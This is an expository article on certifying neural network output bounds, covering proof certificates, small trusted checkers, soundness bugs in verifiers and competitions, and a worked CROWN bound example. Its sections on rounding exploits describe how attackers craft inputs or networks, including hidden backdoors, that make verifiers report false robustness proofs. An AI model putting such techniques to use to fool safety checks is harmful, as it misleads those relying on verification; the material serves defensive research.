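# Checking neural network output bounds: untrusted solvers, certificates and small proof checkers

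## What is being certified, and who has to be trusted?

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the field that proves mathematical statements about programs. It aims to prove that a trained network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a region, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) trace the subject's popularity partly to a paper by Szegedy and colleagues, who found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could alter the class an accurate network gave it. The standard example of verification is a proof that no such change exists around a given image.

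A program that attempts these proofs is called a verifier. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it can decide every query of the kind it supports. An incomplete verifier sometimes answers "unknown". Unsoundness is more serious because the verifier sometimes answers "proved" when a counterexample exists, and the user can't tell from the answer alone.

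The strongest verifiers are large programs optimised for speed, and they have bugs. In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, Komendantskaya (2025) judges it close to infeasible to prove a mature verifier correct. An alternative is to let the verifier search for a proof by any method and record what it finds, then have a much smaller program check the record. What the record has to establish depends on the network and the property.

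### The network, the box and the margin

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, define a feedforward network in the usual way, as a sequence of layers of numbers. The first layer is the input. Each later layer takes weighted sums of the numbers in the layer before, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(h) = max(0, h), to each result. In symbols, with v_0 = x the input, W_i the weights and b_i the biases of layer i,

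v_i = ReLU(W_i v_{i−1} + b_i),

and the last layer omits the ReLU. In a classifier the last layer has one number per class, the logit of that class, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. A classifier for handwritten digits might take 28 × 28 = 784 pixel values and return ten logits.

An input box fixes a lower limit l_i and an upper limit u_i for each input coordinate and contains every x with l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i for all i. For an image x̂, the condition "every pixel may change by at most ε" gives the limits l_i = x̂_i − ε and u_i = x̂_i + ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it makes sense to clip the limits to that range, so that with ε = 0.01 a pixel at 0.995 may range from 0.985 to 1. Cordeiro and colleagues give such a specification, which requires each change to be at most ε in size and the changed image to be a valid image.

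The box allows all pixels to change at once and independently, so it contains many patterns of faint noise. It usually leaves out the same digit shifted one pixel to the left, because a shift can change a pixel from black to white. A box doesn't have to surround an image. Cordeiro and colleagues describe ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, in which a network receives five measurements about another aircraft and chooses one of five pieces of steering advice. One of the benchmark's properties is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Intervals on the five measurements express this condition and together form a box.

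Now let c be the correct class and z_c(x) its logit at input x. For every other class j, define the margin

m_j(x) = z_c(x) − z_j(x).

Suppose a verifier has found, for every rival j, a number L_j > 0 such that m_j(x) ≥ L_j for all x in the box. Then the network predicts c everywhere in the box. The proof takes two lines:

1. Take any x in the box and any rival j. Then z_c(x) − z_j(x) = m_j(x) ≥ L_j > 0, so z_c(x) > z_j(x).
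2. This holds for every rival, so c has the highest logit at x, and x was arbitrary.

With ten classes, the verifier needs nine such bounds, all positive. The inequality is strict because a margin of exactly 0 is a tie, and the prediction would then depend on how the software breaks ties. If c is the class that the network gives the original image, and nobody has confirmed that this class is right, the same argument shows that the prediction is stable but not that it is correct.

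The margin is convenient for another reason. The last layer is linear, so its rows for classes c and j can be subtracted before anything else happens:

m_j(x) = (w_c − w_j) · v(x) + (b_c − b_j),

where v(x) is the last hidden layer and w_c, w_j are the two rows of weights. The margin is therefore the output of an ordinary ReLU network with a single output, and a method for bounding network outputs from below will bound margins too.

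A lower bound on the margin that is at or below 0 doesn't show whether the network is robust. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and one hidden unit h = ReLU(x), and let z_c = 2h + 0.5 and z_j = h. A crude method that bounds the two logits separately gives z_c ≥ 0.5 and z_j ≤ 1, so the margin is at least −0.5. This bound is valid but weak, since the margin equals h + 0.5 and is never below 0.5. Now change the logits to z_c = h and z_j = 0.5. The crude method again gives −0.5, but this time the margin really is −0.5 at x = 0, where the network predicts the wrong class. To show that the second network is fragile, someone has to provide an input that it misclassifies, such as x = 0.

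### Why "no counterexample" needs a proof

Verifiers usually receive the question in negated form. Isac and colleagues define a query as a network together with a condition on its inputs and outputs, and ask whether any input satisfies the condition. The condition describes the bad outcome, so here there is one query for each rival j, to determine whether the box contains an x with m_j(x) ≤ 0. If it does, the query is satisfiable and x is a counterexample. If it doesn't, the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds for that rival.

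A counterexample is much easier to check than the answer "no counterexample exists". Given a counterexample, a user confirms that each coordinate lies within its limits, runs the network once and compares two logits. This check works however the verifier found the input, even if the verifier has bugs. The answer "no counterexample exists" gives the user no input to run, and trying every input is infeasible. Even if each of 784 pixels could take only three values, the box would hold 3^784 images, a number with 375 digits.

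The argument must cover the whole box at once. Isac and colleagues give a toy query for which such an argument is short. The network has two inputs, x_1 between 2 and 3 and x_2 between −1 and 1, and the question is whether its output can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The first hidden unit receives x_1 − x_2, which is at least 1, so its ReLU outputs at least 1. The second unit receives −2 times that value, which is at most −2, so its ReLU outputs 0. The network's output equals the second unit's value, so it is always 0 and never lies between 0.25 and 0.5.

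The argument is easy because each of the two ReLUs either passes its input on throughout the box or returns 0 throughout it. In a realistic network, many ReLUs can do both (they are "unstable"), and an exact analysis may have to consider up to 2^n combinations for n unstable units. The verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, even when the property consists only of linear limits on inputs and outputs. Because the problem is in NP, every satisfiable query has a counterexample that can be checked quickly. For unsatisfiable queries, no known format guarantees short proofs, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists. Certificates for neural networks can therefore be very long in the worst case, and their practical value depends on the cases people care about being easier.

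### Producer, certificate and checker

The arrangement has two programs and one piece of data. The producer is the solver that searches for bounds. It exports a certificate, which contains whatever another program needs in order to confirm the claim. The checker reads the network, the property and the certificate, and accepts or rejects. Write G for the network, P for the property ("every margin is positive on this box") and C for the certificate. The theorem one wants to have about the checker is:

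if check(G, P, C) = accept, then P holds of G.

George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, give essentially this statement as the intended form of theorem for TorchLean, a framework for neural networks inside the proof assistant Lean (a program that checks mathematical proofs people write in it). They write the conclusion as Φ(⟦G⟧), where ⟦G⟧ is the mathematical function that the network's computation graph G describes. The distinction between G and ⟦G⟧ matters because a network file is only a list of operations and numbers until somebody defines what the operations mean.

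The theorem covers every certificate C, regardless of where it came from. The producer may have bugs or round numbers carelessly on a graphics processor, and its programmer may even be malicious. If the theorem holds, none of this can cause a false acceptance, and a bad producer can at worst write certificates that the checker rejects. A rejection shows only that this certificate was not good enough. P may still be true, and another solver, or the same one with more time, may produce a certificate that passes.

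The user must give G and P to the checker directly. If the checker took them from the certificate, a faulty producer could supply a valid proof about a smaller box or a different network.

Keeping a strong solver outside the trusted part has a clear benefit. George and colleagues compared bound computations written in Lean with an external solver on 30 queries about small digit classifiers. The best Lean method proved 6, while the external solver found strong enough bounds for 13. They count an external solver's result as established only once the Lean checker has replayed the exported data.

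The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for an accepted result to be true. It excludes the producer but includes the checker's code, the compiler and hardware it relies on, the definition of what the network computes, and the statement of the property. The property statement is easy to overlook. Most verifiers take properties in a format called VNN-LIB, which, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, has no formally defined meaning and accepts only the negated form of the property, so users have to negate it by hand. Their one-line definition of robustness becomes a couple of thousand lines for an image classifier. If one of those lines has the wrong sign, a valid certificate may prove the wrong property.

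Komendantskaya argues that the scheme is worth having only if the checker is significantly simpler than the verifier and there are strong guarantees that the checker's code is correct. If the checker isn't simpler, the user has to trust one large unverified program instead of another. Correctness is hard to guarantee even for a short program, which can still compute with rounded numbers or leave out a case.

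### Where the idea comes from

The idea of relying on a small proof checker is half a century older than neural network verification. In 1968, the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn conceived Automath, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer could check it. Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022), in *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*, treat it as the first system of its kind. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, report that de Bruijn answered the objection that the checking program may be wrong by saying that it only has to check whether each step follows one of a small number of logical rules. The program can therefore be small enough for a mathematician to read, even if the proof takes up megabytes, and anyone who doubts the result can check the same proof with a program of their own. Barendregt and Wiedijk say that a system that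 allows this satisfies the de Bruijn criterion.

The de Bruijn criterion requires somebody to store the proof. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) compares this with the LCF approach, in which a proof assistant need not keep a proof because it can create theorems only by calling a small trusted kernel of code. That works well for software built around such a kernel from the start. A neural network solver already exists as a large body of fast numerical code, and making it output a proof record is less work than rebuilding it around a kernel.

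The same division of labour appeared in computer security in 1997. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* addresses how an operating system can safely run a stranger's program inside its own memory. The stranger attaches a proof that the program obeys a published safety policy. A digital signature would only show who wrote the program, and trusted people make mistakes too. The host works out from the program what the proof has to establish, then checks the proof with a simple validator. It needs to trust only that validator and the soundness of its own policy. If somebody tampers with the program or the proof, validation will usually fail, and if it still succeeds, the altered program is also safe. Finding the proof may be slow, but the stranger does it once, in advance.

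The trusted part can be small. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes a system for proof-carrying code, built by a group at Princeton, in which the logic, the definition of safety and the checker total fewer than 2,700 lines.

The closest precedent for neural networks is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true/false values to a formula's variables makes the formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers to look for faults in chip designs, with a formula that is satisfiable exactly when a fault exists. Goldberg and Novikov observed the asymmetry described above in *Verification of Proofs of Unsatisfiability for CNF Formulas* (2003): a user can easily check a satisfying assignment but has to trust the solver when it answers "unsatisfiable". Zhang and Malik mention in *Validating SAT Solvers Using an Independent Resolution-Based Checker* that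 quite a few entries in the 2002 solver competition had turned out to have bugs.

A SAT solver of this type learns new clauses (statements of the form "at least one of these holds") from each dead end it meets. Zhang and Malik had the solver log which earlier clauses each new one came from, and their checker rebuilt the chain step by step until it reached the empty clause, which is a contradiction. The logging added fewer than twenty lines to the solver. Goldberg and Novikov logged the learned clauses themselves. Their checker tested a clause by assuming it was false and following the forced consequences, which should lead to a contradiction. Writing the clauses to disk took about 10% of the solver's running time. These logs were generally shorter than Zhang and Malik's, but checking them took more work. Goldberg and Novikov noticed that their checker might accept a proof from a buggy solver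 if the solver had mistakenly learned a clause that happened to follow anyway. This is not a defect, because the checker only has to establish whether the formula is unsatisfiable.

According to the SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020), the organisers have required proofs as certificates in the tracks for unsatisfiable formulas since 2013, and in 2020 they extended the rule to every participant in the main track. They also stopped accepting step-by-step logs, because no recent participant had wanted to produce them, as they were too complicated and took up too much space. Even so, a few runs in 2014 wrote proofs of more than 100 gigabytes. The designers of any certificate format must choose how much the solver writes down and how much the checker recomputes, and in SAT solving the checker has come to recompute more.

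Neural network verifiers adopted proof production late. Isac and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, no neural network verifier could yet produce a proof for its "no counterexample" answers, and they added proof production to Marabou, a verifier that reduces queries to systems of linear inequalities. The first proof checker for CROWN is harder to date. CROWN is a family of methods that bound a network's output by passing straight-line approximations of its nonlinear parts through the layers. In 2025 Cordeiro and colleagues compared eight existing tools and credited Marabou with proof certificates, but not αβ-CROWN, the best-known verifier of the CROWN family. George and colleagues described a checker for certificates of the αβ-CROWN type in 2026. A comparison of eight tools could easily miss a research prototype, so an earlier checker for CROWN-style bounds may exist.

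## Why is a verifier's own verdict not enough?

Researchers have caught verifiers reporting that they had proved properties that were in fact false. This has happened in tests, in the field's annual competition and in deliberate attacks. Some of these errors are programming bugs, others come from rounding in the solver's arithmetic, and the worst occur on networks built to exploit that rounding. All of them are hard to catch because nobody knows the right answer to a difficult query in advance.

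### Programming bugs

At the 2023 VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a benchmark of vision transformers (a type of image classifier). No other tool could find a counterexample to any of them, but the results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, recount this incident and propose a benchmark with known answers. They pick a random point near the edge of an input box and train a network to misclassify it, aiming for a rival logit that exceeds the correct one by at most 0.01. They also train the network to classify correctly every other point in the box that an attack algorithm can find. They then run stronger attacks, including one with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and discard every case in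 which an attack finds a counterexample. This leaves 206 false properties with hidden counterexamples, across 26 small networks with 10 to 75 inputs, and a verifier that reports any of these properties as proved has a bug.

αβ-CROWN, NeuralSAT (which borrows clause learning from SAT solvers), PyRAT (a French tool that propagates sets of values through the network) and two versions of Marabou each had 100 seconds per query. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly verified 29 of the 206 queries, made up of all 10 on a network with tanh units and 19 of 20 on two vision transformers. Depending on how they split the problem into cases, αβ-CROWN wrongly verified 10 or 7 and NeuralSAT 10 or 4. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims, though neither could handle the transformers. No tool made a false claim on fully connected networks or plain convolutional ones with ReLUs.

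The errors of αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, and all their false proofs were for networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its average. The library correctly handled only windows that move by exactly their own width. When a network used a different step, the library computed bounds for the wrong function without warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, although its developers suspect the interaction with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser.

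Several of the benchmark's creators also develop αβ-CROWN, and to their credit they published a bug in it. But passing the benchmark is weak evidence that a verifier is sound. Zhou and colleagues tested this by deliberately adding bugs to αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT. In one experiment, the verifiers skipped a random share of the cases they should have examined. On the four networks tried, the share had to reach 38% to 45% before either verifier "proved" a single false property, so a verifier that skipped a third of its cases would have passed.

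### Incorrect results in the competition

VNN-COMP gives a tool 10 points for each correct answer and deducts 150 for each incorrect one. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the organisers generally don't know the right answers, so they penalise a claimed proof only if another tool submits a valid counterexample. A tool therefore also earns 10 points for a false proof that no other tool refutes.

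In 2025 the organisers found that some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another because the machines rounded differently. They therefore published two sets of results, one that required an exact violation and one that allowed an error of 10⁻⁶. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise in which a counterexample that violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ earns points but can't refute another tool's proof. Two tools can therefore give opposite answers and both score. The table shows the incorrect results on the main set of benchmarks for the seven tools that took part in both years.

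| Tool | 2025, exact | 2025, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| αβ-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The organisers put missing and invalid counterexamples in the same column, so these figures aren't counts of false proofs. Agate, a newcomer, has the highest count in 2026, at 955. Its developer attributes the poor result partly to a last-minute bug that spoiled the counterexamples it wrote out. SobolBox is also a special case, because it samples inputs and optimises from the best ones, and its developer describes its "proved" answers as unsound.

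The two 2025 columns are more informative because they differ only in the tolerance. On a benchmark of 200 image queries, NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, claimed 190 proofs and came first under the exact rule. With the tolerance, counterexamples contradicted 19 of those proofs, and NNV came last. For larger networks, NNV includes a method with only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the result. The competition also used a 50-query version of SoundnessBench. αβ-CROWN received credit for counterexamples to all 50 queries, yet under the exact rule NeuralSAT kept its points for claiming to prove 12 of them, and CORA for 18. With the tolerance, NeuralSAT's total of incorrect results rose by 12 and CORA's by 18.

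In 2026 a tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties in the vision transformer benchmark, where αβ-CROWN proved 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. Its claims may all be true, but Marabou's perfect result in 2023 looked just as good at the time. The competition cannot distinguish a true claim from a false one when nobody finds a counterexample.

### Rounding inside the solver

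A solver can also give a wrong answer even when its code does what the programmer intended. Computers store most numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of binary digits, and round the result of each operation. Most verifiers treat the arithmetic as exact.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned this mismatch into an attack. Their target was MIPVerify, a complete verifier that asks Gurobi for the smallest margin in the box and reports the network as robust if the answer is positive. They left the networks alone and chose only the inputs:

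1. Take an image that MIPVerify reports as robust and multiply all its pixels by a brightness factor. Search for a factor at which MIPVerify still answers "robust", although reducing the factor by less than 10⁻⁷ changes the answer. The smallest margin in the box is now barely above 0.
2. Use the solver to find an image in the box whose margin is within about 10⁻⁷ of that minimum.
3. Change patches of this image at random by at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, staying inside the box, and keep the changes that lower the margin. Stop when the network, run in the ordinary way, misclassifies the image.

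Step 3 works because rounding errors accumulate across the layers. Jia and Rinard found that a tiny change to one pixel could make the logits jump by much more than the change itself, even when no ReLU switched between passing its input on and returning 0. They constructed misclassified images for each of five ways of running the network in PyTorch, a standard software library. (Some of this error arises in the network's own arithmetic, which a later section takes up.)

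They also proved that the kind of image sought in step 1 exists. The smallest margin in the box around an image changes continuously with the image, so if it is positive for one image and negative for another, it must take every value in between, including values as close to 0 as the attacker likes.

A user could insist on a margin of at least 0.001, far above the error of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ that Jia and Rinard allowed for in the solver's answers. This would probably stop the attack just described, but it fails when the attacker also supplies the network.

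### Networks built to exploit rounding

A toy example shows why. Take one input x between 0 and 1 and three hidden units: a = ReLU(x), and b and c, which ignore the input and always output 10¹⁷. Let the margin be

m = 0.5 − (a + b − c).

In exact arithmetic b and c cancel, so m = 0.5 − x. At x = 1 the margin is −0.5 and the network is wrong. Suppose a solver computes the margin from left to right in 64-bit floating point. Near 10¹⁷ the representable numbers are 16 apart, so a + b rounds to 10¹⁷ for every x in the box. Subtracting c leaves 0, so the margin comes out as 0.5 everywhere, and the solver reports a lower bound of 0.5 for a false property. A threshold of 0.001 doesn't catch the error. Subtracting c from b first gives the right answer.

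In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues built networks that exploit rounding errors to hide a backdoor (a trigger that makes the network misbehave) from a complete verifier. Jia and Rinard also showed that someone who controls the weights can make CROWN report wrong results. Such an attacker is a realistic threat when a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from outside.

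The standard repair is to round outwards, which means the solver rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In the toy network, a + b then lies between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁷ + 16, the lower bound on the margin falls to −15.5, and the verifier correctly fails to prove the property. Some incomplete verifiers already did this in 2020. PyRAT's developers now claim floating-point soundness, but their 2026 description limits the claim to ordinary processors. They entered that year's competition on a machine with a graphics card. αβ-CROWN can use 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, but an attacker can defeat the extra precision by choosing a larger constant.

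Careful rounding in one part of a verifier isn't enough either. MIPVerify uses an interval arithmetic library in its preparatory steps and then passes the main problem to Gurobi. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) tested it on networks with backdoors that depend on the order of additions. MIPVerify detected none of the backdoors and wrongly reported a robust accuracy of 97%, the share of test images it certified as correctly and stably classified.

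### Would other safeguards do?

One way to avoid certificates is to run several verifiers and compare their answers. This catches a false proof when the tools are independent and at least one finds a counterexample, which is how most penalties for false proofs in VNN-COMP arise. But comparison fails when the tools share code. On one of the pooling networks in SoundnessBench, αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT reported the same nine false proofs because both relied on incorrect output from the same library. PyRAT could neither prove nor refute those properties, so it did not expose the error. Shared components are common. For example, six of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition list Gurobi as required or optional. Comparison is also least useful on queries that only one tool can solve, which is where the strongest verifier matters most.

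More searching for counterexamples can't replace a proof either. SoundnessBench contains 206 cases in which strong attacks missed an existing counterexample. On two networks, Zhou and colleagues found that the counterexamples lay on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classifies correctly, in boxes that extend 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction. Attacks do improve. The verifiers in the original study found few of the hidden counterexamples. A year later, αβ-CROWN was credited with finding all 50 in the competition's version, though its team knew more than most about how they had been hidden.

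Known answers can also come from logic. One VNN-COMP benchmark translates 100 random Boolean formulas, half of them satisfiable, into small ReLU networks, so the organisers know the correct answer to each query. SobolBox received 33 penalties on it in 2025. Such benchmarks only find bugs in the operations they include. The pooling bug, for example, went unnoticed until somebody tested a network with an unusual step.

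The most thorough alternative is to prove the solver's code correct. Such a proof would have ruled out the pooling bug, and with a faithful model of floating-point arithmetic it would cover rounding too. People have done this for small certifiers. Komendantskaya's judgement that it is close to infeasible looks right for the leading tools, because the proof would have to cover Gurobi and the graphics card libraries as well as the verifier, and every new optimisation would require more proof work. The code also changes quickly. Two developers created Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. It had no incorrect results, which is encouraging but is little evidence that the next version will be correct.

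Certificates avoid this problem. A checker with the right definition of average pooling would have rejected the false proofs of αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT even if nobody knew about the bug, provided it didn't also rely on auto_LiRPA. It could also determine whether ACT's 200 answers deserve their points, if ACT could write certificates for them. The organisers of VNN-COMP listed mandatory proofs for "no counterexample" answers as a longer-term goal in 2025 and again in 2026.

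## How does a solver find a lower bound on a logit difference?

A solver of the CROWN family starts from the logit difference and works back towards the inputs. Where it meets a ReLU that could go either way, it substitutes a straight line. At the end it has a linear formula in the inputs, and the minimum of a linear formula over a box is easy to find. The whole calculation can be done by hand for a network with two inputs, two hidden units and three classes:

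h_1 = x_1 − x_2, h_2 = x_1 + x_2

a_1 = ReLU(h_1), a_2 = ReLU(h_2)

z_0 = a_2 + 0.6, z_1 = a_1, z_2 = 0.5·a_2 − a_1 + 0.3

Each input lies between 0 and 1, and class 0 is correct everywhere in this box. At the center, x_1 = x_2 = 0.5, the logits are 1.6, 0 and 0.8, so the network classifies that input correctly. To show that it classifies every input in the box correctly, a solver must find positive lower bounds on two margins, m_1 = z_0 − z_1 and m_2 = z_0 − z_2.

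The exact minima are easy to find here. Throughout the box, x_1 + x_2 is never negative, so a_2 = x_1 + x_2. The first margin is m_1 = a_2 − a_1 + 0.6. If x_1 ≥ x_2, then a_1 = x_1 − x_2 and m_1 = 2x_2 + 0.6. Otherwise a_1 = 0 and m_1 = x_1 + x_2 + 0.6. In both cases m_1 is at least 0.6. The second margin is m_2 = 0.5·a_2 + a_1 + 0.3. Since a_1 and a_2 are never negative, its minimum is 0.3, at x_1 = x_2 = 0. Both margins are therefore at least 0.3 throughout the box, so the property is true.

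This argument treated the two states of a_1 separately. A realistic network has too many combinations of states to check one by one, so solvers first try methods that cover them all at once.

### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest such method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, layer by layer. It needs two rules. For a weighted sum y = w_1·x_1 + … + w_n·x_n + b, where each x_j lies between l_j and u_j, the rule depends on the sign of each weight:

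- lower limit of y: b, plus w_j·l_j for every positive weight, plus w_j·u_j for every negative weight;
- upper limit of y: b, plus w_j·u_j for every positive weight, plus w_j·l_j for every negative weight.

The limits swap for a negative weight because a larger input then makes a smaller contribution. For a ReLU whose input lies between l and u, the output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u), because ReLU never decreases. The input box is valid by definition, and valid limits going into a layer give valid limits coming out, so the limits are valid at every layer. On the example, IBP gives the following limits.

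| Value | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| h_1 | −1 | 1 |
| h_2 | 0 | 2 |
| a_1 | 0 | 1 |
| a_2 | 0 | 2 |
| z_0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| z_1 | 0 | 1 |
| z_2 | −0.7 | 1.3 |

The simplest way to find a lower bound on a margin is to subtract the highest possible value of the rival logit from the lowest possible value of z_0. This gives m_1 ≥ 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 and m_2 ≥ 0.6 − 1.3 = −0.7. Both bounds are valid, but because they are negative, they don't show that z_0 is larger than either rival.

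The three limits used here are exact. The logit z_0 falls to 0.6 at (0, 0), z_1 reaches 1 at (1, 0), and z_2 reaches 1.3 at (1, 1). But these are different inputs. The logits z_0 and z_2 both grow with a_2, so z_2 can't be at its highest when z_0 is at its lowest, and separate limits for each logit don't include that relationship. No method that bounds the logits one at a time can therefore prove this property, even with exact limits.

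### Bounding the difference directly

Subtracting the last layer's rows, as described earlier, partly solves this problem by making the margin a single output. For m_2, this gives 0.5·a_2 + a_1 + 0.3. Both weights are now positive, so IBP puts both hidden values at their lower limit of 0, and the bound rises from −0.7 to 0.3, the exact minimum.

Subtracting the rows does not change the bound on m_1. The margin is a_2 − a_1 + 0.6, and IBP still gets −0.4 by combining a_2 = 0 with a_1 = 1. No input gives both values, because a_2 = 0 only at (0, 0) and a_1 = 1 only at (1, 0). The subtraction accounts for the dependence between the two logits, but a tighter bound on m_1 requires accounting for the dependence between the hidden units, which share the inputs x_1 and x_2.

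*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CROWN, states its main criterion in terms of separate bounds on the two logits and mentions only in a footnote that bounding the difference is better. Current tools routinely bound the difference. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes Luna, a new C++ implementation of the CROWN methods, which appends the required differences to the network as one more linear layer. With plain IBP, this new layer must first be multiplied together with the linear layer before it, because otherwise IBP would still bound the logits separately and arrive at −0.7. CROWN's backward pass does this multiplication automatically.

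IBP gives loose bounds on most networks trained in the ordinary way, because it ignores how units depend on each other and the resulting error accumulates from layer to layer. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) obtained tight bounds by including the IBP bound in the training objective. This doesn't help someone who has to verify an existing network without changing it. CROWN is slower than IBP, but it keeps track of how the hidden units depend on the inputs.

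### The two lines around a ReLU

Take a ReLU whose input h lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes its input on throughout the box and can be replaced by h. If u ≤ 0, it can be replaced by 0. Neither replacement loses anything. The remaining case is the unstable one, l < 0 < u, in which the graph has a bend at 0. CROWN encloses the graph between two straight lines:

α·h ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l), for any fixed α between 0 and 1.

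The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). To see that it is never too low, consider the two sides of the bend:

- For h between l and 0, the ReLU is 0, and the line is at least 0 because h ≥ l.
- For h between 0 and u, the ReLU is h. The line minus h equals l(h − u)/(u − l). Here l is negative and h − u is at most 0, so the result is at least 0.

The lower line passes through the origin with slope α. For positive h it is at most h because α ≤ 1, and for negative h it is at most 0 because α ≥ 0. Any α from 0 to 1 therefore gives a valid lower line, whereas the upper line is fixed.

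The upper line's error is largest at the bend, where the line has height −ul/(u − l) and the ReLU is 0. For h_1 in the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is 0.5·h_1 + 0.5 and its largest error is 0.5.

### Passing the objective backwards

CROWN now rewrites the margin step by step, from the output to the inputs. For m_1:

1. Start with the margin in terms of the last hidden layer: m_1 = a_2 − a_1 + 0.6.
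2. Replace the ReLUs. The second is stable, so a_2 = h_2. The first has the coefficient −1, so the margin is smallest when a_1 is largest, and a safe lower bound needs the upper line. This gives m_1 ≥ h_2 − (0.5·h_1 + 0.5) + 0.6 = h_2 − 0.5·h_1 + 0.1.
3. Replace h_1 and h_2 by their definitions: m_1 ≥ (x_1 + x_2) − 0.5(x_1 − x_2) + 0.1 = 0.5·x_1 + 1.5·x_2 + 0.1.
4. Take the minimum over the box. Both coefficients are positive, so both inputs go to 0, and m_1 ≥ 0.1.

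The bound is positive, so the network can never choose class 1. It is 0.5 below the true minimum of 0.6 because the formula in step 3 takes its minimum at (0, 0), where h_1 = 0 and the upper line has its greatest error, 0.5. At (1, 0) and (0, 1), where h_1 is at one of its limits, the formula gives the true margins, 0.6 and 1.6.

The improvement over −0.4 comes from the third step. Before the solver chooses an input, it combines the contributions of x_1 through the two hidden units, and they partly cancel. IBP never combines them. The solver must also subtract the logits before applying CROWN. If it applied CROWN to z_0 and z_1 separately, it would get z_0 ≥ 0.6 and z_1 ≤ 1, and the margin bound would be −0.4 again.

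The same procedure works for any number of layers. Suppose the solver has a lower bound of the form A·y + c, where y is the output of a linear layer with weights W and biases b. Substituting y = Wx + b gives (AW)·x + (A·b + c), without loosening the bound. At a ReLU layer, the solver uses the lower line for each positive coefficient and the upper line for each negative one. It multiplies the coefficient by the line's slope and adds the coefficient times the line's constant to c. For an upper bound, it reverses the choice of lines. Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting formula is valid everywhere in the region, essentially by repeating this substitution.

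### Choosing the slope

The second margin, m_2 = 0.5·a_2 + a_1 + 0.3, has a positive coefficient on a_1, so it needs the lower line, and the solver has to pick a slope. With slope α the backward pass gives

m_2 ≥ 0.5(x_1 + x_2) + α(x_1 − x_2) + 0.3 = (0.5 + α)·x_1 + (0.5 − α)·x_2 + 0.3.

The coefficient of x_1 is positive for every permitted α, so the minimum is at x_1 = 0. The coefficient of x_2 changes sign at α = 0.5. For α up to 0.5, the minimum is at x_2 = 0 and the bound is 0.3. For larger α, the minimum is at x_2 = 1 and the bound is 0.8 − α. Setting α = 0 therefore gives the best possible bound, 0.3, while α = 1 gives −0.2, which doesn't show that the logit difference is positive.

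The original CROWN uses α = 1 here. It sets the slope α to 1 when u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, to minimise the area between the lower line and the ReLU. That area is α·l²/2 + (1 − α)·u²/2. With l = −1 and u = 1, it equals 0.5 for every α, so the slopes tie and the rule gives slope 1, for which the proof fails. If x_1 were limited to 0.99 instead of 1, the rule would give slope 0 and the proof would succeed.

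The best slope depends on the whole margin, but the area depends only on a single ReLU, so a fixed rule is bound to choose badly on some queries. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave both lines the slope u/(u − l), which is 0.5 in the example and works there. But CROWN's rule did better on average when Zhang and colleagues measured the largest change per pixel that each method could certify for each of 100 images. CROWN's average was 21% higher on a four-layer digit classifier with 1,024 units per layer (0.00997 against 0.00823), and 26% higher on a seven-layer network for small colour images.

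α-CROWN replaces the fixed rule with a search. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, give every unstable ReLU its own slope and look for the slopes that make the final bound as high as possible:

maximise over α: the minimum over x in the box of L(x, α),

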